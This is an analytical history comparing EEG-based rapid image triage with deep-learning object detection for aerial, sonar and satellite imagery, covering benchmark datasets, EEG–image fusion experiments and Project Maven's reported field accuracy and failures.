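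The human figure is much less solid because it came from one person, Andrej Karpathy, who describes the experience in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*. He practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 from the test set at about one a minute. He chose from a list of all 1,000 categories, each illustrated with 13 examples. A second person, who practised on only 100 photographs and labelled 258, had an error rate of 12.0%.

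With a sample of 1,500, the margin of error on Karpathy's 5.1% error rate is about one percentage point either way. Kaiming He and colleagues' lead of 0.16 points is far too small to show that their system was better. They also needed to combine six networks to get that lead, and their best single network had an error rate of 5.71%. Combining people's answers helps too. On the 204 photographs that both annotators labelled, Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that at least one of the two was right on all but 2.4%, while GoogLeNet's error rate was 4.9%.

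In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked the contest's validation photographs and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that a third of the photographs showed more than one category. Russakovsky and colleagues had found only about five wrong labels among Karpathy's 1,500 photographs. Allowing five guesses per photograph makes up for some of these faults, but the faults are another reason to ignore a gap of 0.16 points.

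About 60% of Karpathy's errors were failures of knowledge, such as confusing two breeds of dog or overlooking a category on the list. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved objects that were small or thin in the photograph, and Russakovsky and colleagues found no human errors with that cause. GoogLeNet's trouble with small objects was a bad sign for satellite images, in which a vehicle may be only a few pixels long. Russakovsky and colleagues also cautioned that their result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general.

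The contest mattered to the EEG programmes because it showed that software could learn a thousand categories without hand-written rules. It had little direct connection to EEG triage, since Karpathy had a minute for each picture and an RSVP viewer has a tenth of a second.

### Small objects and large ones

Networks trained on everyday photographs did poorly on overhead images. One reason, according to *Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2019), is that photographs mostly show objects from the side, while satellite images mostly show them from above. New training images can fix that, but size is a harder problem.

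*xView* (Lam, Kuzma and colleagues, 2018) describes a satellite dataset whose objects range from 10 to 10,000 pixels across. Pooling handles both extremes poorly. In a network that shrinks its feature maps sixteenfold, as the photograph networks above did, a 10-pixel car covers less than one cell.

One remedy is a feature pyramid. The detector combines the finer maps from its early layers with the coarser maps from later layers, then detects small objects on the fine maps and large ones on the coarse maps. In Li, Wan and colleagues' tests, a standard detector called Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 28% on ships and 49% on airports. A version with a feature pyramid reached 72% and 71%, but it also had a deeper network, so the gain can't all be attributed to the pyramid.

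Engineers can also vary the size of the training images. Lam and colleagues first trained a detector on tiles 300 pixels wide and got a mean average precision (mAP) of 14.6%. When they added tiles of 400 and 500 pixels, the mAP rose to 25.9%. The score for construction sites rose from 2% to 17%, probably because the smallest tiles had cut most sites into pieces. *Satellite Imagery Multiscale Rapid Detection with Windowed Networks* (2018) recommends separate detectors for objects as different in size as airplanes and airports, and reports that running both detectors adds almost no time.

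### Objects at any angle

Most objects appear upright in photographs taken from the ground, but a lorry seen from above can point in any direction. A lorry 20 metres long and 5 metres wide covers 100 square metres. If it lies diagonally in the image, the smallest upright box around it has sides of (20 + 5)/√2, or about 17.7 metres. The box covers 312 square metres, so more than two thirds of it is tarmac or other lorries.

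In a full lorry park, these boxes overlap heavily. Detectors normally delete a box that overlaps a more confident one, on the assumption that both mark the same object, so they also delete correct boxes around neighbouring lorries.

Xia, Bai and colleagues (2017) dealt with this in *DOTA*, a dataset of aerial images, by having experts mark the four corners of each object. They then changed Faster R-CNN so that it could output boxes at an angle. For each corner, the network predicts how far the true position g lies from the corner x of an upright candidate box, as a fraction of the box's width w:

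t = (g − x) / w

It does the same vertically, using the box's height. Xia and colleagues scored this detector against the marked corners and got a mAP of 54.1%, compared with 40.0% for the same detector trained on upright boxes. The score for large vehicles rose from 14% to 38%, and for ships from 10% to 37%.

Rotated boxes matter most when an analyst wants to count the lorries in a column, and less in triage, which requires only one correct detection per chip.

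### Large scenes with few targets

DOTA's images are up to about 4,000 pixels on a side, too large for the detectors of the time to process whole. Shrinking them to a quarter of their width would reduce a 30-pixel vehicle to seven or eight pixels. Xia and colleagues instead cut each image into 1,024-pixel tiles, starting a new tile every 512 pixels, so that an object cut by the edge of one tile would usually be whole in the next. They ran the detector on every tile, then combined the results and removed duplicates. Manor and colleagues had cut up their satellite image for human viewers in the same way. *Visual Instruction Pretraining for Domain-Specific Foundation Models* (2025) still uses 1,024-pixel tiles, with a smaller overlap.

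Tiling makes large images manageable but produces a huge number of empty tiles, each of which can trigger a false alarm. The benchmarks barely measure this problem because their images are crowded. DOTA averages 67 labelled objects per image, while a search of open country may cover many square kilometres that contain no targets.

*Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) reports a better test, a search of about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China. The network processed 19.6 million overlapping image chips and flagged about 9,300, or one in 2,100. A program then grouped neighbouring detections into about 2,100 candidate sites for people to check. The network's average accuracy on test images was 98.2%, but that figure alone was a poor guide to its usefulness, because wrongly flagging 1.8% of the chips in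 the search would have produced more than 350,000 false alarms.

### Labelled images, and where they ran out

Before DOTA, researchers had little data to train on. NWPU VHR-10, a widely used collection, had 800 images and 3,651 labelled objects, mostly in clear conditions. Three much larger sets appeared between 2017 and 2019. Detectors have improved a good deal since then, so the first scores on those sets are now only of historical interest.

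| Dataset | Imagery | Labelled objects | Categories | First scores (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOTA (2017) | 2,806 images | 188,282 | 15 | 30% to 60% on upright boxes |
| xView (2018) | 1,400 sq km | about 1 million | 60 | 15% to 26% |
| DIOR (2019) | 23,463 images | 190,288 | 20 | 38% to 66% |

The scores don't show which datasets are harder, because the categories and detectors differed. *Object Detection in Aerial Images* (2021) describes a later, larger version of DOTA with almost 1.8 million objects in 18 categories.

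Average precision varied widely between categories. On DOTA, the best result was 81% for planes but only 33% for bridges. On xView, the categories for pickup trucks and for huts or tents both scored below 1%, although each had more than a thousand labelled examples. The dataset divides trucks into eight kinds, and a pickup seen from space looks a lot like the others. An analyst who needs to tell a missile carrier from an ordinary lorry faces the same difficulty. Helipads, which the San Diego team had used to test EEG triage, reached 45% in Lam and colleagues' best run.

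xView had military backing. Its creators worked for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the satellite company DigitalGlobe, or supported their work. But the public categories are things like cranes, barges and buses, with no battle tanks or missile launchers. DOTA and DIOR have none either.

Engineers had several ways to train networks with fewer labels. The most common was fine-tuning, in which a network learns first from millions of ordinary photographs and then from a smaller set of aerial images. Its early filters for edges and textures are useful for both. Engineers could also train networks on simulated images. *Change Detection in Satellite Imagery With Region Proposal Networks*, from a US defence information centre, describes software that renders helicopters against different backgrounds and can produce unlimited images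 with perfect labels. Networks trained this way must still work on real images, which may differ from the simulation in ways its designers didn't foresee.

Marcum and colleagues got good results with fewer than 100 missile sites to train on. But a missile site is a large installation with a recognisable layout, and a single vehicle gives a network far less visual information. Learning from a few examples remains a research problem, as *Generalization-Enhanced Few-Shot Object Detection in Remote Sensing* (2025) illustrates.

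A model trained on labelled images from one place may also do poorly on images from another because of distribution shift, a difference between the images it was trained on and those it is used on. Xia and colleagues trained a detector to find planes and small vehicles in an older aerial dataset. It scored 89% on that dataset and 54% on DOTA. A detector trained on DOTA scored only 61% there, so part of the drop came from DOTA being harder. Lam and colleagues pointed out that the next hurricane or earthquake will probably strike somewhere without labelled images, and the same is true of wars.

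### What this did to the case for EEG triage

EEG triage rested on the premise that software recognised objects poorly. By 2018 this was no longer true for many targets that an analyst could name in advance and illustrate with many labelled examples, provided that the new images resembled the labelled ones. Even then, software detected some heavily labelled targets poorly, such as the pickup trucks in xView.

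Honeywell and Columbia had both demonstrated EEG triage on missile sites, so the search for Chinese missile sites shows how much had changed. Four people with no experience in imagery analysis checked the network's candidates in an average of 42 minutes. Marcum and colleagues estimated that this was about 81 times faster than a traditional visual search of the same area, with nearly the same F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall), about 90%. The 42 minutes was the time people spent checking, at a little over one second per candidate, and apparently excludes the network's own running time, although SpaceNews credited it to the computer.

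At 0.86 square kilometres a second, the speed of Honeywell's analysts using EEG, the area in China would take nearly 29 hours of continuous viewing. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different images and measured accuracy differently, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of about forty to one in human time. EEG was also of little use for reviewing the candidates afterwards, because a person who sees one candidate a second can simply press a button.

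The premise still held for targets with few or no labelled examples. A new type of launcher has no training set when it first appears, and a rare one may never have a large set. Disguise causes a similar problem, because a network trained to recognise launchers may have had no examples of one under a net or inside a barn. Xia and colleagues' detector did much worse on a new set of images even though nobody had tried to hide the planes and vehicles in them.

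This left a possible use for EEG triage but didn't show that EEG would work there. A viewer can search for a new launcher from a verbal description, which the detectors of 2018 generally could not do. A disguised launcher is harder, since a camouflage net that hides it from a network may also hide it from a person who sees the image for a tenth of a second.

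## The first tests of both on the same images, 2015 to 2018

From 2015, a few teams tested EEG and software on the same images, which allowed a more direct comparison than the separate searches for missile sites. Most of the software was old-fashioned or very small, which left more room for EEG to help.

### Mines on the seabed

Barngrover, Althoff and colleagues (2015), in *A Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) for the Detection of Mine-Like Objects*, searched sonar images for naval mines. Sidescan sonar builds a picture of the seabed from the echoes of sound pulses, and a mine shows up as a bright patch with a dark shadow behind it. Working with a US Navy research centre, the team collected 450 images of test fields in San Diego Bay, with 150 views of inert mines. The dissertation behind the paper, Barngrover's *Automated Detection of Mine-Like Objects in Side Scan Sonar Imagery* (2014), adds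 that these views came from only 17 mines, which the sonar vehicle passed many times, and describes the images as relatively easy.

The detector slid a small window across each image and compared the brightness of neighbouring rectangles inside it. This technique, which became known for finding faces, does not use a deep network. A learning program chose 36 useful comparisons from about 2.5 million possible ones and arranged them in seven stages. Each stage was trained to keep 99.5% of the mines and throw out half of the empty windows. Seven stages at those rates would keep about 97% of the mines (0.995⁷) and less than 1% of the empty windows (0.5⁷).

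The user could make the detector stricter by requiring neighbouring windows to register a mine as well. The team tried three settings, then showed the flagged chips, five a second, to volunteers wearing a nine-electrode headset.

| Neighbouring windows required | Mines found by the detector alone | False positives per sq km | Flagged chips shown | Viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 146 | 4,384 | 13 |
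| 2 | 96% | 28 | 870 | 6 |
| 4 | 90% | 11 | 415 | 5 |

Six of the volunteers also searched without help from the detector. The team cut each sonar image into 16 large chips and showed 3,920 of them. All six did poorly compared with the detector, although one was much better than the rest.

When the detector went first, the results depended on its setting and on the viewer. At the loosest setting, the detector alone was more accurate than the detector combined with any of the 13 viewers. Several viewers removed false positives while keeping most of the mines, and one removed about 50 per square kilometre. But without a viewer, tightening the detector from zero neighbours to two removed about 118 false positives per square kilometre and lost only about three mines.

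At the middle setting, one of the six viewers improved on the detector, and a couple of others did so over part of the range. At the strictest setting, two of the five viewers improved on it, but the group average was about the same as the detector alone, so EEG helped only with some viewers. The groups at the different settings were partly or wholly different people, so some of the apparent benefit of a stricter detector may come from differences between the viewers.

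### Why the detector went first

Putting the detector first helped the viewers mainly because they no longer had to search for a mine and only had to recognise it. The unscreened chips were 280 by 265 pixels, and the detector's window, sized to hold a mine and its shadow, would fill only 3% of one. The mine could be anywhere in the chip, or cut off at the edge, and the viewer had a fifth of a second to find it. After screening, the chips were 100 by 50 pixels and centred on the suspected mine, so the same window filled nearly half the chip.

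At the strictest screening setting, about a third of the flagged chips held a mine, far too many for the P300, which depends on targets being rare. The team added 2,985 chips of plain seabed to bring the share of mines down to 4%. Barngrover and colleagues acknowledge that these fillers were easier to reject than the detector's false alarms, which helped viewers tell mines from the rest. They also point out that the number of fillers needed depends on the number of mines, which nobody would know on a real mission.

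The fillers also took up the viewer's time. Showing all 3,400 chips at five a second takes more than 11 minutes. In that time, a person without a headset could look at each of the 415 flagged chips for 1.6 seconds. In a press release, *Combining computer vision and brain computer interface for faster mine detection* (2015), the university said the method was considerably faster than inspection by an expert, but the experiments did not time an expert on these images.

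The team got its best results by adding a third stage. For each flagged chip, a program combined the detector's brightness comparisons with the EEG scores of all five or six viewers, using weights it had learned from half of the sonar images. On the other half, it did better than both the detector and the best single viewer. It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from EEG, because the program had learned from extra labelled chips from the same test fields, and the team did not train a version without the EEG scores for comparison. The method also required each of the five or six people to view the same images.

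### Buildings in satellite images

Manor and colleagues used neural networks for both the EEG and the images. Their two viewers, students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem with training in aerial image analysis, looked for buildings in the 9,411 satellite chips. Each viewer completed six sessions of about 9,000 presentations, two at five chips a second and four at ten.

The EEG network received a grid of numbers, 64 electrodes by 64 time points, covering the 900 milliseconds after a chip appeared. Its first filters took weighted sums across the electrodes, much as older decoders did, and later filters detected patterns lasting about a tenth of a second. The image network was very small, with one convolutional layer, one pooling layer and a final layer that reduced each chip to 40 numbers.

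In 11 of the 12 sessions, the image network did better than the EEG network. The combined network did better than either. The first two rows of this table are approximate because they come from the average differences that Manor and colleagues report between the networks.

| Network | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG only | about 67% | about 15% | about 76% |
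| Image only | about 71% | about 9% | about 81% |
| Both, joined as features | 78% | 8% | 85% |
| Both, joined as decisions | 75% | 11% | 82% |
| Both, image part trained without targets | 74% | 13% | 81% |

The combined network had an AUC of 0.92. Its hit rate was 11 percentage points higher than the EEG network's and about 7 points higher than the image network's, with about the same false-alarm rate as the image network. In a set of 10,000 chips with 1,000 targets, it would find about 70 more targets than the image network with no extra reviewing, which is worthwhile if a person is going to view the chips anyway.

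The gain in hits over the image network was statistically significant across the 12 sessions. But they came from two people looking at the same area. The sonar study shows that viewers can differ a lot, so another pair might have gained much more or nothing.

### Joining features and joining decisions

There are two common ways to combine the EEG and the image. In *decision-level fusion*, the EEG network and the image network each learn separately and produce a score for the chip, and another program learns how to combine the two scores. In *feature-level fusion*, the networks hand over the features from which they would have calculated their scores, and a single final layer makes the decision. If e is the list of EEG features and f the list of image features, the final layer calculates

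z = w·e + v·f + b

and turns z into a probability that the chip contains a target:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The weights w and v set how much each feature counts in the sum. The advantage comes from how the network trains. Gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the error that remains after both sources have contributed. If a chip shows an obvious building and the image features push p to 0.99, the remaining error is close to zero and the EEG part barely changes. If a chip shows a small grey roof on grey ground and p is only 0.4, the error is large and both parts adjust. The EEG part therefore learns mostly from the chips on which the image part does badly. With decision-level fusion, the EEG part would train as much on the obvious buildings as on the doubtful ones.

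In Manor and colleagues' experiment, feature-level fusion found nearly 4 points more of the targets than decision-level fusion, and with fewer false alarms.

Decision-level fusion has a practical advantage, though. A user can replace the detector with a better one and only has to relearn how to combine the scores. Feature-level fusion trains the image network jointly with the EEG, so it needs a brain response for every training image. A separate detector can learn from a million labelled objects without any EEG recordings. This probably mattered more than the 4-point difference as labelled collections grew.

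### Training without pictures of the target

The combined network was trained to recognize buildings, so it could not be expected to find other kinds of target. The P300 isn't limited to one kind of target, so Manor and colleagues built a variant for users who can't supply pictures of the target in advance.

In this variant, the image part was an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers (here 256) and learns to rebuild the image from them. The team trained it only on chips without buildings. It learned to encode fields and scrub well, and the team expected chips with unfamiliar content to produce unusual numbers. The final network combined these numbers with the EEG.

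This variant beat the EEG network in every session and matched the balanced accuracy of the image network, which had trained on hundreds of labelled buildings. But the variant had not quite managed without examples. Although its autoencoder never trained on a building, its final network trained on labelled chips of buildings, in the form of those 256 numbers, and the test targets were also buildings. A stricter test would train the final network on buildings and then test it on another kind of target, such as vehicles. Manor and colleagues did not run such a test, so their result is only weak evidence for using EEG to find unfamiliar targets.

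### Was the comparison fair?

The way Manor and colleagues divided their data probably flattered the image network. Each chip overlapped its neighbours by half, and each session showed a chip between one and four times. The team then put a random 80% of the presentations into the training set and tested on the remaining 20%. They do not mention keeping repeats of a chip together. If a chip appeared k times, the chance that a test presentation of it had a twin in the training set was

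1 − 0.2ᵏ⁻¹

which is 80% for a chip shown twice and 99% for one shown four times. Even a chip shown only once could share half its ground with a neighbour in the training set. The image network may therefore have recognised some places instead of recognising buildings.

The EEG network could not benefit in this way, because the viewer's response to a chip differs each time. But it was trained and tested within the same session, an advantage that had also raised scores in the San Diego airplane experiment.

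Other choices held the image network back. The viewers saw chips of 400 by 400 pixels, at half a metre per pixel. The image network got the same chips shrunk to 50 by 50, or four metres per pixel, so a house 12 metres wide was three pixels across. It also had only one convolutional layer, while winners of the ImageNet contest at the time had many. A larger network working at full resolution would very likely have found more of the buildings.

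These faults affect the image network's score in opposite directions, and the published figures don't show which had the larger effect. They also make the 7-point gain uncertain. EEG's real contribution could be larger if the network scored too well because it had seen the test scenes, since that left EEG less room to help. But if the shrunken images hurt the network's performance, a better network might have found the same buildings that EEG did.

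Manor and colleagues suspected that the images were "too easy" for the image network and proposed harder targets for their next experiment. Their suspicion is a little odd, because the network missed nearly three in ten of the targets. Still, software is good at detecting targets like a building on open ground, and a hidden vehicle would better test whether people detect something that software doesn't.

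The combined network did about as well at ten chips a second as at five, whereas Lees and colleagues found a drop in performance at faster rates. These results may not conflict, because the image half of the network receives the same picture at any speed and could make up for some loss in the EEG half.

### The US Army's fusion experiments

The US Army Research Laboratory started from the same premise as DARPA had a decade earlier. Defense One's *Mind-reading computer could boost ISR image analysis* (2015) reported from the laboratory that computers "aren't very good yet at picking out targets". Also in 2015, *Human-autonomy sensor fusion for rapid object detection* combined brain signals, button presses and computer vision, which raised average precision by 5% over computer vision alone.

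*Heterogeneous Systems for Information-Variable Environments (HIVE)* (Marathe, Files and colleagues, 2017), a report from the laboratory, gives the figures behind this. The 3,000 images showed ordinary indoor and outdoor scenes, and the targets were chairs, containers, doors, posters and stairs. Viewers wearing electrodes saw five images a second and pressed a button when they saw the target. Four detectors, none of them a deep network, processed the same images. The team combined the sources by decision-level fusion, weighting each by its reliability on earlier images. The figures are averages for five viewers.

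| Sources | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Best single detector | 0.253 |
| Four detectors | 0.309 |
| Four detectors and three EEG decoders | 0.305 |
| Four detectors and the best EEG decoder | 0.320 |
| Four detectors and the button | 0.322 |
| Four detectors, the best EEG decoder and the button | 0.324 |
| Four detectors and a perfect human filter (simulated) | 0.385 |

Adding all three EEG decoders made the result slightly worse, because the two weaker ones contributed more noise than information. Adding only the best one improved the result, but so did adding the button presses. When the team already had the button presses, EEG raised the score only from 0.322 to 0.324.

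After each button press, the team scored the images from the previous second by how closely their timing fitted the viewer's usual reaction time. Used alone to identify which images contained a target, the button presses had a mean average precision of 0.389, compared with 0.264 for the best EEG decoder. This weakens a main argument for EEG triage, that nobody can match button presses to images at high speed. Matching would have been harder at ten images a second, since twice as many images would fit into the second before each press.

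The last row of the table shows the most that a human filter could have added. The team simulated a viewer who always knew whether an image contained a target and removed every box from images without one. This raised the score only to 0.385, because a yes or no for the whole image cannot correct a badly placed box. The real viewers, using EEG and the button together, achieved about a fifth of the possible gain. Badly placed boxes matter less in triage, so a good filter would help more there.

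For a later experiment with 15 viewers, Marathe, Files and colleagues replaced one of the detectors with a version of the Toronto network that had won the 2012 ImageNet contest, with its last layer retrained on their own images. Combining people and software gave significantly higher average precision than any other method. The combination also had the highest average AUC for whole images, and the highest AUC for 13 of the 15 viewers when the task was to find an image with any of the targets. But its AUC was not significantly higher than that of the retrained network alone.

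That test was somewhat unfair to the viewers. They had looked for one kind of object at a time, but the analysis counted an image as a target if it contained any of the five. A viewer who was looking for chairs and rightly ignored a door was therefore marked as missing a target. The team acknowledged that this lowered the human scores. Even so, a 2012 network with a new last layer nearly matched eight sources combined, and image networks were still improving quickly. Marathe, Files and colleagues conceded that the difficulties of using brain signals "in most cases render them inferior" to fast computer vision.

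How the sources were combined also mattered. A standard Bayesian method, which assumed the sources were independent, did worse with people and software together than with software alone. Adding a person therefore does not always help, because a poor EEG score can worsen the results of a good detector.

### Deep networks for reading EEG

EEG researchers could also use deep learning, and they could reasonably hope it would improve the classification of brain signals as much as it had improved image recognition. In *EEGNet*, Lawhern and colleagues (2016) introduced a small convolutional network that could classify several kinds of brain signal, including the P300 and the rhythms linked to movement. Earlier researchers had mostly built a separate network for each kind of signal.

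EEGNet is small because it uses depthwise convolution, in which each output draws on only one of the maps a layer receives. If a layer receives eight maps, each covering 64 electrodes, and produces 16 outputs, depthwise convolution needs 64 × 16 = 1,024 weights. An ordinary convolutional layer needs 8 × 64 × 16 = 8,192, because every output draws on all eight maps. A network with fewer weights is less able to memorise the noise in its training examples, which matters for EEG because calibration supplies so few responses to targets.

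Shamwell, Lee and colleagues (2016), in *Single-trial EEG RSVP classification using convolutional neural networks*, tried a larger network at the Army laboratory. They eventually wanted to train EEG and image networks together, as Manor's team did, but started with the EEG network. They trained it on data from 18 people at once, while the older decoders used a separate model for each person. SPIE's *A novel convolutional neural network for deep-learning classification*, an article by the same team, reports an AUC of 0.72 for the network and 0.71 for the best older decoder.

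A single model for 18 people is convenient, and matching their individual models with it is an achievement. But it removes the need for calibration only if it also works on people who were not in the training data. The gain in accuracy was very small, and the team said they did not yet have enough results for a meaningful statistical comparison. In the ImageNet contest, by contrast, the first deep network had cut the error rate by more than a third.

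The difference comes largely from the data. A photograph of a car contains plenty of information about the car, and a better network can extract more of it. A single EEG response is much noisier, partly because the electrodes also pick up electrical activity from muscles. New Atlas' *US Army reads soldier's brain waves to speed up image analysis* describes a soldier in one of the laboratory's tests who made the recording harder to read by clenching his jaw.

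A simple model shows how much this costs. Suppose a decoder's scores after targets average δ higher than its scores after other images, and that both sets of scores vary around their averages in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The AUC is then

AUC = Φ(δ / (σ√2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUC of 0.72 means that δ is about 0.8σ, so the scores overlap heavily. If the viewer saw each image four times and the noise was different each time, averaging the four scores would halve σ and raise the AUC to 0.88. Nine showings would raise it to 0.96. A better decoder can lower σ too, by filtering out any noise that looks different from a P300, but noise that looks like a P300 will remain unless the viewer sees the image again.

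More training data would help the decoder filter out some of the noise in EEG. Shamwell and colleagues say that learning accurately from raw EEG requires extremely large training sets, and their network began to memorise its examples if they trained it for too long. But they also say that the noise inherently limits how accurately anyone can read a single response.

Some mistakes would remain even without noise. In the Army's earlier test with armed and unarmed people, Marathe and colleagues averaged the viewers' responses, which removes most of the noise. The average response to unarmed people still fell between the responses to armed people and to empty streets. The decoder still misclassified many unarmed people as targets even when the team kept only the decoder's most confident classifications.

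## Automated detection in military use, 2017 to 2026

In April 2017, while the US Army Research Laboratory was still testing combinations of EEG and computer vision, the Pentagon set up a small team to deploy detection software that didn't use EEG. Project Maven, as it was called, started with drone video. By 2026 its software also searched satellite images and had users in every US combatant command (the headquarters that run operations in a region, or in a field such as space). Much of what the public knows about its accuracy comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book about the project in 2026.

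### Software first, then a person

Maven dealt with the same problem that had led DARPA to EEG. US forces recorded more images than analysts could look at. Bateman and Manson (2026), in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, mention five people who watched drone video all day and still missed a lot.

The first version drew a box around each person, vehicle or building in the video, labeled it, and tracked it. According to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), the team connected this version to Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps program that calculated each object's coordinates and plotted them on a map. Analysts had previously done this by hand. An EEG score could not have been used with Minotaur this way, because it doesn't give an object's position within the image.

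Kraus (2026) notes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, that satellites are harder to shoot down or jam than drones. In 2020, the team began training models on satellite photographs. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a trial that summer at an Army base in North Carolina. A program scanned satellite images, identified a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps to confirm it. When they did, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

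This is the software-first arrangement that Sajda and colleagues had tested on missile sites, minus the EEG.

The name Maven now covers two products. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's NGA Maven analyses imagery, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025). The software company Palantir's Maven Smart System combines imagery with many other kinds of information. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how models put a yellow box around each potential target in a live satellite or drone feed, and people then check the labels. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered the Smart System to become a program of record, which gives it a long-term place in the budget. The system also includes large language models, but Manson told Bateman that these speed up later steps and do not find the targets in the images.

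### Did EEG triage enter service?

The public descriptions of Maven give no sign that it did. The six basic capabilities that CSIS lists for the Smart System include computer-vision detections and nothing that involves brain signals. The agency's own account, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, covers computer vision and generative AI but not EEG. (GEOINT is short for geospatial intelligence, the analysis of imagery and maps.)

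*Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) also suggests that analysts at the agency did not take up EEG triage. It covers six decades of attempts to automate imagery analysis, from Cold War satellite film to Maven, but does not mention the method. Shelby Pierson is a former director for analysis at the agency, where DARPA held the final tests of its three EEG prototypes, and would probably have mentioned EEG triage if analysts there had adopted it. Instead, Pierson writes that the 2000s brought better sensors and more computing power but "no fundamental shift in tradecraft".

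None of this rules out a small or secret use of EEG. Maven's budget is classified, and Kraus notes that the project has been exempt from freedom of information requests for years. But routine use would require equipment, training and contracts, and it would be surprising if all of these had stayed hidden for a decade.

The volume of imagery probably explains the choice of software over EEG better than accuracy does. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of its images. Honeywell's analysts had searched about six times faster with EEG than by hand. At that rate, an analyst would still need 14 years, whereas a detector can work through the images faster by running on more computers.

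### The first trials, 2017 to 2019

The earliest public accuracy figures come from December 2017, when the team tried its software on video from ScanEagle, a small drone. Government Executive reported that the software correctly identified objects such as people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time after a few days, and about 80% of the time after just over a week.

The team had trained the software on thousands of hours of archived video from the Middle East, but first used it in a place that looked different. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, said there might be more scrub, fewer buildings, or animals that had not appeared in the training video. The team refined the algorithm six times in about eight days. The improvement therefore came mostly from fitting the software to one place, and a detector that had reached 80% there could score lower at the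 next site.

Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, describes the same period less favorably. The special operators who first received the software in Somalia found it useless and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them get some use out of it, but more than half of its detections were still wrong. *The AI that transformed American warfare* (2026), another review of the book, adds that the early algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses. In Afghanistan the next year, they mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings.

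The software also detected people whom analysts had missed or noticed late. Just before one drone strike, an analyst noticed a shepherd who had walked into view 40 seconds earlier. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. During a live raid, according to Kraus, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

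These cases show that a detector can help people who watch video for hours, but they can't show how often it helps, because the cases were picked afterwards. In the shepherd's case, the team chose a video in which a person had already been slow to spot the shepherd. The review does not report how many other boxes the software drew, so readers can't tell whether it was quick only because it also marks many other objects, such as trees, as people.

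In 2019, a detection that seems to have been correct may have contributed to a mistake. US forces were raiding the Syrian compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi and had most of their cameras trained on it. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, reports that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, who says they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected that claim. Maven had only detected a vehicle, which did not show who was inside.

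### Deserts, jungle and snow

Maven's clearest recorded failures came from distribution shift. *The AI that transformed American warfare*, citing Manson's book, reports that models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people appeared against thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy in the Philippines was 30% "or lower" and that the objects were different as well as the background.

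A convolutional network learns whichever filters reduce its errors on the training images, rather than a separate concept of a person that applies in any setting. If nearly all of the people in those images stand on pale ground, training will strengthen filters that respond to a dark shape on a pale surface. The same filters may barely respond to a person against dark jungle.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 caused a similar collapse, with detection scores falling to between 10% and 30%. Manson told The Wire China that the algorithms could not recognise tanks, or objects in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they could not help assess damage.

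The corps and its contractors collected new satellite images, including some of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and retrained the models on them, after which the scores began to recover. By May, according to Kraus, the corps was often passing locations of possible targets to Ukraine, about 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. These counts show that the system had become useful, but its hit rate can't be calculated from them because nobody has published how many targets it missed.

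EEG triage could in principle have helped in those first weeks, because it does not need to be trained on pictures of snowy tanks. But the gap lasted about three months at most, and an analyst without electrodes could also recognise the tanks. EEG would have helped only by letting analysts get through the images faster.

The gap has probably shortened since. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, describes a system that lets troops train a new model in the field in hours or days instead of months. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, did not say how accurate such models are. But if a usable model takes a day to train, a viewer with electrodes would only briefly be the sole alternative to a manual search.

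Detection models still need constant adjustment for weather and terrain. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed the Smart System, reports that soldiers noticed the algorithms getting worse as the weather changed and had developers revise them. In GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*, Whitworth says the NGA keeps many models because it can tailor them to different situations. This is a sensible way to handle distribution shift, but somebody must notice that conditions have changed and choose or train another model. A commander who needs the system on the first day of a war in a new place may not have time for that.

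### False alarms over open country

*The AI that transformed American warfare* reports that Maven still produced ten incorrect detections for every square kilometre it assessed long after it reached Ukraine. This may be the most informative figure in Maven's record, because it measures the burden on the person who checks the results.

Over an area the size of the images in Honeywell's test of EEG triage, Maven's rate would produce about 2,000 false detections, compared with about four for Honeywell's analysts using EEG. Spending one second on each of Maven's false detections would take a person ten seconds per square kilometre, longer than Honeywell's analysts needed to search one by hand.

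The comparison is unfair to Maven because Honeywell's analysts had to find only missile sites, which are large. Maven is used to find vehicles and many other kinds of small objects, and nobody could search for a single tank as fast as Honeywell's analysts covered the ground. Maven's users can also raise the confidence threshold, or look only at detections near a road or a known base.

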